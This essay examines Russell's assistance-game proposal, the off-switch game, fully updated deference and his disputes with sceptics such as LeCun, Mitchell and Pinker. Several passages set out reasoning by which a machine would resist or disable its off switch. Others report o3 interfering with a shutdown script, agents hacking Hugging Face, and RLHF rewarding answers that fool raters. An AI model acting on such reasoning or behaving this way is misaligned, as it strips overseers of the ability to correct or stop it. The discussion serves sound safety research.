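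Finding the best pair of strategies for players who hold different information is generally among the hardest problems that computer scientists study. Here only θ is private, and the paper proves that Robbie needs to track only the present state and its current probabilities for θ, which makes the problem exponentially easier, though still hard. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later reduced the computation by another exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational.

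The solution also assumes that Harriet and Robbie can agree on their strategies beforehand, which the 2016 paper concedes is infeasible in reality. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a rival research agenda, raises the related objection that in an efficient solution the human might simply transmit θ to the machine, which would then use ordinary reinforcement learning. The game leaves that transmission abstract, although getting people's intentions across to a machine is much of what makes alignment hard.

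### The off switch, with numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which appeared at a conference the following year, applied the idea to Turing's suggestion of turning off the power. Robbie is considering one action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing Harriet, for instance by disabling its switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell Harriet its plan and wait while she decides whether to allow the action or switch it off.

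In Russell's book the action is booking an expensive hotel. Robbie does not know how much Harriet would like it and thinks its value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to +60. Booking at once is worth +10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Robbie waits for Harriet to decide, there is a 60 per cent chance that the booking is good for her and she allows it, in which case it is worth +30 on average. Otherwise she switches Robbie off, which is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18 on average, more than either alternative, so Robbie waits.

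This does not depend on the particular numbers. Write *U* for the action's value to Harriet and E for an average over Robbie's beliefs. Then for any beliefs at all,

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting for a Harriet who always chooses correctly, because she takes the better of *U* and 0 in every case. The right side is the best Robbie can do alone, since it must choose once for all cases. Waiting is strictly better unless Robbie is sure that the action is not harmful, or sure that it is not beneficial, in which case the two sides are equal. Here the advantage is 8, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the booking would leave Harriet worse off, by 20 on average, and she would prevent it.

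Robbie waits because Harriet's decision carries information. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth only +5 and Robbie would do better to book the hotel. For the same reason, Robbie has no incentive to accept a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, because it reveals nothing about the hotel. The incentive to wait comes from Robbie's uncertainty about the objective combined with Harriet's tendency to choose well.

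### When waiting stops paying

The incentive weakens if either condition does. Suppose Robbie has learned more about Harriet and now thinks the value of the booking lies between −10 and +90. Booking at once is worth +40, and waiting for a perfect Harriet is worth 0.9 × 45 = +40.5, barely better. Now suppose Harriet chooses wrongly one time in ten, however much is at stake. Waiting is worth +40.5 on average when she chooses correctly and −0.5 when she chooses wrongly, because she then blocks every good booking and allows every bad one. Overall, waiting is worth about +36.4, so Robbie books the hotel without asking.

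| Robbie's belief about the booking | Harriet's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 0 | +10 | 0 | +18 |
| −40 to +60 | 10% | +10 | 0 | +15.4 |
| −10 to +90 | 0 | +40 | 0 | +40.5 |
| −10 to +90 | 10% | +40 | 0 | +36.4 |

When Robbie is very unsure, it keeps deferring to Harriet unless she is wrong more than about 30 per cent of the time. In the better-informed case, it stops deferring when her error rate is just over 1 per cent. If Robbie were completely certain, it would stop deferring if there were any chance of her making a mistake.

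The paper uses a more realistic Harriet, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how quickly Harriet becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules Robbie's own best guess. The first term grows with Robbie's doubt and with Harriet's good sense. The second is what Robbie would expect to lose if her interventions were random. The researchers do not think the robot should always wait. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

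The paper finds that a robot produces the most value when its doubt matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making machines as doubtful as possible. Extra doubt makes the robot more deferential but less useful, and the loss grows as the number of possible actions increases. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, but the table shows that it is not sufficient.

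### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's circle argued that this incentive fades when it matters most. The standard statement is *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on Arbital, a wiki that Yudkowsky used to set out his views on alignment. In its example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be the true one, and no single outcome does well on all three. The AI starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the first must be wrong. The other two remain equally likely, and a compromise would do badly on both. The programmers know which one is right, so the AI does better by shutting down and letting them pursue it, even if they are less competent.

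The AI has another option besides the deference Russell describes. It could avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself with its greater skill. This is possible because the case for deferring assumes that people's behaviour reveals what they want. An AI that foresees this option has a reason to resist shutdown now, before it has learned anything. Suppose Robbie could block the switch, read Harriet's old travel records until it knew exactly how much she would like the hotel, and then book only if the value was positive. That would also be worth +18. If Harriet errs one time in ten, waiting for her is worth only +15.4, so Robbie would block the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in the off-switch paper, noting that the result holds only if the human's decision is the robot's sole source of information.

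Defenders of Russell's approach reply that a robot that really has learned what Harriet wants should ignore her if she presses the switch by mistake. They argue that it makes no sense to ask a machine to learn from people indefinitely and never reach a conclusion. Robbie would not deprive Harriet of anything by reading her records, since it books the hotel only when she would like it.

The reply works if the machine learns the right values. Arbital concedes that if people could specify a starting point from which an AI would reliably learn true human values, they would have solved most of the problem and could let it improve itself at any speed. The worry is that nobody knows how to do this. An AI with a flawed starting point would process all the evidence, settle on the wrong values and resist correction as firmly as a machine with a fixed objective.

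Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which tries to explain the dispute to lay readers, illustrates this with an AI that is determined to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

The two sides therefore disagree about the purpose of an off switch. Russell's version works if the switch is meant to correct a machine's temporary ignorance. But a switch meant to protect against mistakes in the machine's design has to work when the design is wrong, and the mathematics does not guarantee that.

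### A sign error, a wrong prior

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which Yudkowsky's MIRI supported, illustrates that gap with a numerical example. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to a human, and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action yields either +2 or −50. A safe alternative always yields 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so that it values the action at 2 + 52θ, which is either +2 or +54.

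The faulty robot is correctly uncertain about θ and treats the human's instructions, including an order to shut down, as evidence about it. But it prefers the action whatever θ is, so it continues regardless of what it learns. In 5 per cent of games, a faulty robot faces a θ of 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

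Carey then tried some repairs. If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown command, the average rises to +0.9, because the human can order the safe alternative and shut down any robot that disobeys. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down and achieve nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have gained by continuing, it has no reason to resist shutdown, but then the slightest gain from dismantling the switch for parts is enough to make it do so.

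Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify and which the rest of the system had no incentive to remove, even if the system's prior or reward function was wrong. He thought it was feasible to describe such a system within Russell's framework, but he objected to treating uncertainty about the objective as a substitute for a working shutdown switch.

A later paper, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), lists four conditions under which a machine playing an assistance game is guaranteed to shut down when it should. The machine must be able to work out the hidden facts that determine what is good for the human, know everything the human has observed, and be able to control its own shutdown. The human must never request a shutdown when continuing would be better, which few people could promise.

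Robbie's model of Harriet can also be wrong. To learn from her choices, Robbie has to assume how they relate to her preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard assumptions are wrong in most applications. Researchers have tried to make these models more realistic, learn them from data, and work out how much error the method can tolerate.

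Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, complains more broadly that too many components have to be right. Robbie needs a prior that includes Harriet's real preferences, an accurate model of how she behaves, a correctly written reward function and a correct grasp of its own actions. If each of the four had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, all four would be right about 66 per cent of the time. This may be too harsh, because parts can be slightly wrong without causing a disaster, and a machine with plenty of doubt has room to correct itself. Carey's sign error shows that some small mistakes are still fatal. But every alternative also has parts that must work, including Carey's verified module.

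The prior is probably the hardest part. It has to be wide enough to include what people really want, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. But Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally intractable, so engineers would have to use shortcuts, and any shortcut may leave out something that matters. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers could use their knowledge of human preferences to build priors that favour deferring. According to the off-switch paper, a prior more uncertain than the evidence warrants would make the machine somewhat less useful.

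### When the machine knows more

The original off-switch game also assumes that Harriet knows everything Robbie knows. That is a strange assumption for a theory about machines more capable than people, and a group at Russell's own centre dropped it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell as a co-author, describe a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

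| Computer | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of +1. They do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. When it asks, she knows the code is new, so she refuses on version 1.0, where it would crash the machine, and agrees on version 2.0. This raises the average to +7/4. The assistant therefore runs older code without asking, even though she is perfectly rational, because this serves her better.

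Giving the person more information does not always make the assistant defer to her more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits for her if she knows only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it acts alone on one type of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The researchers also construct cases in which allowing the assistant one extra message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

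Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. In Russell's proposal, the person knows her own preferences and the assistant does not, so the second case does not apply. Once the assistant has learned those preferences, the second case can apply. This is the problem of fully updated deference again, this time derived within Russell's own group.

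A defender can fairly say that an assistant does nothing wrong if it skips the question and raises the person's payoff. The paper's answer is that the payoff may not represent everything she cares about, which is the problem that led Russell to propose uncertainty. The researchers do not know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. They also kept the assumption that asking carries no penalty, and Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had shown in 2022 that the original result depends on it. In the narrower hotel example, where waiting is ahead by only half a point, a small annoyance to Harriet would be enough to stop Robbie asking.

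### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, built a much larger one in the video game Minecraft (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). A person sees the plan of a house and builds it from blocks on a small grid. An AI assistant can also place and remove blocks but cannot see the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. Both players gain a point for each correct move and lose one for each incorrect move.

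PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Most of its early moves were mistakes, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from choosing how to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the program uses these predictions to look ahead. AssistanceZero trained with a simulated person based on recordings of five people building houses.

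Working with a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 per cent of each house and cut the builder's moves from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent and saved only a few moves. After a practice build, sixteen volunteers each built the same house alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with an expert human helper, in random order. On average, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

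This shows that the approach can produce a useful helper in a fairly complicated setting, but it provides little evidence about control. The assistant had no off switch to protect, and the researchers drew the training and test houses from the same collection, so they could give the assistant a suitable prior, which nobody can do for human preferences in general. They did not compare the assistant with a system trained fully by the methods behind chatbots, because those methods do not fit the game well.

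*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-wrote, presents the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to play a repeated assistance game. Over many rounds, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

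The person's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what has already happened in the game. The researchers prove that if preferences do respond to earlier events, there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn. Real preferences often change this way, as Russell argued about the news feed.

### How developers train today's models

Nothing public suggests that any leading developer trains its language models by solving assistance games. In the dominant method, as Laidlaw and colleagues described it in 2025, developers train a model first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and finally to produce responses that human raters prefer, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This last stage treats human judgements as evidence of what people want, as Russell's third principle requires. But it rewards the model for high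 ratings, so a response that fools the rater scores as well as one that helps. Because raters usually judge one response at a time, training also gives the model little incentive to ask what the user meant.

The researchers left language models to future work but sketched a possible approach. One model would play a user with a hidden task and talk with the assistant over several turns. Another model, which knew the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user and would have a reason to ask questions.

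*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants in conversation with simulated users whose goals, taken from real chat logs, are hidden from the assistant. The design resembles Russell's proposal, though the paper does not use his terms. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) explicitly uses the assistance game for language-model agents that can ask clarifying questions while they carry out tasks. The researchers deliberately gave the agent a model of the user that differs from the simulated users in its tests, because no real assistant will have a perfect model of the person it serves.

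## The dispute with other scientists over the book

Most critics of assistance games agreed with Russell that advanced AI could be dangerous and doubted only his remedy, but many other AI researchers and some well-known scientists in other fields doubted the danger itself. Russell argued in print that they were wrong, and they replied in newspapers, journals and, in 2019, a long string of Facebook comments.

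### Oren Etzioni's survey

The dispute began three years before the book was published. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote in MIT Technology Review that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He was criticizing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which used surveys of researchers to estimate when machines might match human intelligence.

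Etzioni had arranged a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main professional society for AI researchers sent a single question to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future, so by his measure 92.5 per cent of respondents did not foresee superintelligence.

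Russell had chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni used that answer as evidence against Russell's own view. That autumn Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity, whereas Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about it. More than half of those who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's figures could also have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, and that his reasoning would excuse people from worrying about climate change.

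Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey, because a guess about when superintelligence will arrive is not an opinion about whether it is dangerous. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He praised his data as unique but did not defend using predicted dates to infer views about danger. On the remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell".

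### "The Not-So-Great AI Debate"

Russell answers the sceptics in a chapter of *Human Compatible*. He starts with arguments he thinks are hardly worth refuting, such as the claim that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and then turns to four more serious ones.

One objection is that superhuman AI is impossible. In 2016 a panel of AI researchers for the long-term study AI100 wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The panel gave no evidence, and he suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field by denying that it could succeed.

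Few people could now defend the panel's claim in its original form. Mukunda's *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) noted that in three years OpenAI's models went from being good at grade-school maths to solving the Navier-Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. The solution took the models 88 hours. The doubters have therefore narrowed their objections to particular companies and methods. Mukunda argues that learning gets harder the more one already knows, and Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* holds that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build a superintelligence. Russell himself said in 2020 that deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, would stall unless researchers combined it with older ideas in AI, so he also underestimated how far it would go.

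Another argument is that the danger is too far off. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. He thought AI development was more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

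Ng's argument has aged worst of the four. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, added that the leading labs were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure. Employees may overrate what their companies can do, but a request for the means to slow down is unlikely to be advertising. The fellows who ruled out superintelligence within ten years were right, though many of them may have overestimated how long it will take.

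Russell compared the suggestion that people could always switch a machine off to hoping to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares, since the machine would have foreseen the move. His comparison assumes a machine that can already outmaneuver people over its off switch, and nobody has shown that present systems can. But it does show why the suggestion isn't reassuring about a superintelligence.

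The fourth argument came from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, who held that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees, he argued, survive only because humans let them. People still make a version of Kelly's argument. In a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected to the term "general intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

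Present systems are uneven, excelling at mathematics while failing at tasks that people find easy. But Russell's reply does not depend on ranking intelligence on a single scale, because a machine could lag behind people in many ways and still defeat them in the few that decide who is in control. The unevenness does weaken any assumption that the dangerous skills must all arrive together, and if they arrived separately, people would have some time to react.

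Russell also answered the charge that people who worried about AI risk were ignorant. Etzioni had compared Musk and Hawking to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell replied that nobody could call Turing, Wiener, Good or Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, unqualified to discuss the subject. The blog Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had made a similar case with a list of researchers that included David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. Such lists refute the claim that only outsiders worry, but they can't show that the worry is justified, since Etzioni, Ng and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had impressive careers too. Russell gave reasons for most of his answers, and these advanced the dispute, but it stalled when he called his opponents' arguments denial.

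### Coffee on Facebook

In September 2019, a few days before the book came out, Russell debated LeCun in the comments on LeCun's Facebook post sharing *Don't Fear the Terminator*. LeCun had written the Scientific American article with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. It argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that machines have no survival instinct because, unlike animals, they never had to evolve. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, also joined the comments. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the conversation.

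Russell restated his point about coffee as a small mathematical model. The robot's only reward is 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability *p* that a person switches it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can press a button that disables the person, its expected reward rises to 1. It will therefore press the button however small *p* is, provided that pressing takes no time and carries no other penalty. This is the simplest case of instrumental convergence, and Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that his opponents could not argue away.

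Zador asked who had decided that attacking the person was the best solution, since people might retaliate or build robots whose only purpose was to protect them. In the model, if an attack ruins the errand with probability *q*, attacking has an expected value of 1 − *q*, so the robot should attack only when *q* is smaller than *p*. Zador thought such cases would be extremely rare. He compared Russell's robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and offers 642 and −638.

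This is a fair point. Russell's model proves that an innocent goal can give a machine a motive to resist shutdown, but not that violence is usually the best way to act on that motive. Zador then weakened his own case by suggesting that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell pointed out that he also wants to avoid a machine nobody can switch off.

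LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them no safeguards. A car without brakes would kill people, he wrote, but nobody would leave out the brakes. In the model, a safeguard is a penalty *c* subtracted when the robot harms a person. If *c* is larger than *p*, the robot leaves the button alone. But it still loses *p* whenever it might be switched off, so it has a reason to look for an unpenalized way to prevent that, such as locking the kitchen door. The designer can forbid that as well. The main disagreement is over whether the list of prohibitions can ever be complete, and the coffee example does not settle it.

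LeCun had other lines of defence:

- The robot's wish to survive would end once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of an errand, but not of an open-ended goal such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which another participant had already mentioned.
- Engineers could add new terms to the objective whenever bad behaviour appeared, much as societies pass laws. It would even be easier, because nobody can rewrite a person's motives directly. This works as long as the machine permits the change, but a machine clever enough to protect its switch would have the same reason to protect its objective.
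- A second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time with similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell found this terrifying and said the National Rifle Association would approve. LeCun replied that he had in mind a police force with authority over AI systems only.

Bengio also worried that a system cleverer than people might foil their attempts to give it a harmless objective. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objective. He compared these to the judge in a pair of neural networks, which learns to spot fake images made by the other network. Bengio, who had helped invent that method, replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed, the other network learns to produce the one kind of output that gets past it. This was the best technical objection to LeCun's proposals,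 because a superintelligent machine would presumably also exploit the weaknesses of whatever system set its objective.

Then LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell answered that this made his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, a mistake LeCun had said only very stupid people would make. LeCun called the story unremarkable, since companies correct side effects when they emerge. Each was partly right, because the episode shows that competent engineers can choose bad objectives and that they can replace them when the system has no means of resisting.

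Russell changed the story when he retold it the following year. In that version he asks why Facebook stopped using clicks, and LeCun answers that it was "the incorrect objective". In the thread, Russell gave that answer himself.

LeCun's claim that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such" was harder to defend. Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. Profit-seeking companies had produced it, and fossil fuel companies had planned for the political fight decades ahead and won. LeCun himself had written that failures to control corporations and governments were a more immediate existential threat than AI, and nobody designs those failures either.

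Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance that people can align machines with their values, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. LeCun described the disagreement similarly. He thought both sides agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective and that people must be able to update it, but disagreed about how likely anyone was to build a powerful system with a bad objective that could not be changed.

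### Tests, rogue agents and what LeCun says now

In 2019 LeCun could also say that almost no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then did their task without reference to any objective. Companies have since released agents that pursue a task over many steps, so researchers can look for the behaviour the two men argued about.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the interference stopped when they stated clearly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems.

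The first result fits Russell's account, since the model was given a task and a shutdown would have kept it from finishing. The second fits LeCun's, because one more sentence of instruction restrained the model. But the researchers wrote that sentence after they had seen the failure. Adding a safeguard after a failure is acceptable in an experiment, but much less so with a system that can do serious harm the first time it fails.

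The incidents of 2026 took place outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about such events. He considers them totally preventable, and told her that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

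LeCun may well be right that better engineering would have prevented these incidents. But they are the kind of failure Russell had warned about, in which an agent does what it was asked and causes damage its designers did not want. In 2019 LeCun argued that no competent designer would leave out the brakes. Now he says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The Hugging Face attack counts against his earlier confidence in designers, though it does not show that an agent was trying to preserve itself, still less that extinction is likely.

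LeCun gave other reasons for calm in Seoul in October, when he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system with superpowers cannot suddenly appear. Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, also reports his view that, outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. Gradual progress would give people warnings, which would help if they acted on them.

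His own plans are for machines closer to those Russell worries about. At Brown University (2026) he said that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous", and he wants machines that can predict them and plan ahead to meet an objective. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his argument that built-in guardrails will make such machines safe by construction, as careful engineering and regulation do for aircraft. A machine that plans to fulfil a given objective within limits that people wrote down fits Russell's standard model well. Its safety then depends on whether the guardrails cover enough, the question on which the Facebook thread ended.

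LeCun is the only one of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. Bengio, who mediated in 2019, later warned that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity, particularly through self-preservation and deception. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution. The three won the prize for the same work but disagree about the danger, so their credentials can't settle the question.

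### Would an intelligent machine know better?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, raised a different objection in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, which she wrote for the New York Times shortly after the book appeared. She began with Russell's example of a climate control system that has to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level and decides to eliminate the human population. She argued that such a machine is supposed to have general wisdom and social skills far beyond ours, yet it has no common sense.

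Melanie Mitchell argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system whose reasoning is hard to separate from its emotions, desires and sense of self. She expected a generally intelligent machine to take many decades or even centuries to build, if people ever built one. She thought its goals would develop along with its intelligence through living in human society, tempered by common sense and social judgement, rather than people "inserting" them. She borrowed an illustration from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, just as people cannot use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill.

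In his chapter, Russell partly replied to Brooks, who had said that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society for its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answered that the program might understand the problems perfectly well, but they would be "none of its concern" if its objective left out what people care about. He drew on the philosopher David Hume, who argued that reason cannot supply goals. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

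This refutes Brooks's objection but only partly answers Mitchell's. Russell's car has a goal that somebody typed in, and Mitchell denied that anyone could build general intelligence that way. She admitted that she could not prove this, but Russell could not prove the opposite either, because Hume's point shows only that intelligence and good values can be separate in principle, not that they will be separate in the machines people actually build.

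Language models have since given each side some support. They learn about the world and about human wishes from the same text, so they usually interpret requests correctly, and a chatbot asked to reduce carbon dioxide does not propose exterminating people. This has made stories about machines that take instructions literally less convincing. But a model trained on human ratings can identify what its user needs and still give a different answer that earns a higher rating. Hofstadter's guess has fared badly, because a model that can run code can calculate quickly.

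Mitchell is still sceptical. Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, reports that she doubts language models have the internal models of the world that people use to deal with novelty. She also objects to calling AI systems devious or scheming. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports that she attributes chatbots' seemingly hidden agendas to their training data. That may be true, but if training data leads a system to sabotage its own shutdown, the sabotage still happens.

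Her position has changed in one way that helps Russell. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and wants researchers to study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. If machine intelligence is alien, nobody can assume it will have human common sense.

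In *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a 2019 review in *Nature*, David Leslie objected that Russell's account of intelligence was inconsistent. The charge has some basis. Russell defines intelligence as success in getting what one wants, which applies even to a bacterium, but his warnings depend on the much richer idea of a machine that can do everything people do. He acknowledged the problem in 2020, when he said that the notion of generality "still needs to be worked out" and that most definitions amount to saying that humans are general because they can do what humans do. Without a clearer definition, it is hard to forecast when such a machine will arrive. Russell's argument about control does not depend on settling the definition, because a machine needs only to plan better than people in a conflict with them.

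Reviewing the book in Physics Today, Kanta Dihal, a Cambridge researcher who studied stories about AI, also found Russell's definition of intelligence confusing. But the sentence she quoted, about machines whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives, is his definition of a *beneficial* machine. The book's main point is the difference between machines that pursue their own objectives and machines that pursue ours.

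### Steven Pinker and the worry budget

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had argued that the culture of safety in advanced societies would deal with any serious risk from AI. Russell criticised him for this in the book, and the two spoke on a podcast in June 2020. The Future of Life Institute published the transcript as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020).

Pinker denied that an intelligent system has to preserve itself. He pointed out that his iPhone does not resist when he drops it in the toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. Neither example refutes Russell's claim, because a phone does not choose actions to reach a goal, and the bee's death serves the goal it evolved to pursue, the survival of its colony.

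His criticism of Russell's stories was stronger. He said they all involve a machine with one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure, which no engineer would build, since even a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He argued that a machine that gave everyone tumours to cure cancer would be self-evidently unintelligent, and that AI that avoids such idiocies is "just AI".

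Russell called the difference between one goal and many a red herring. A machine with many goals still needs some way to trade them off, which gives it a single ranking of possible futures. That ranking may not match what people want, because a designer could include a thousand considerations and miss a million others. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, for instance, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell had argued on Edge that an optimiser tends to push whatever the list leaves out to extremes.

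Pinker's other safeguard was testing. Russell pointed to Intel's Pentium chip, which passed billions of test calculations and still had an error in division (he remembered it as multiplication). Testing a machine that acts on the whole world would be far harder. Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee a machine's failures, it is also too complicated for the machine to foresee everything, so the machine would have to learn by experiments that take time. That is a good argument against an all-knowing machine, but Russell's fear requires only a machine that plans better than its human opponents, who face the same complications.

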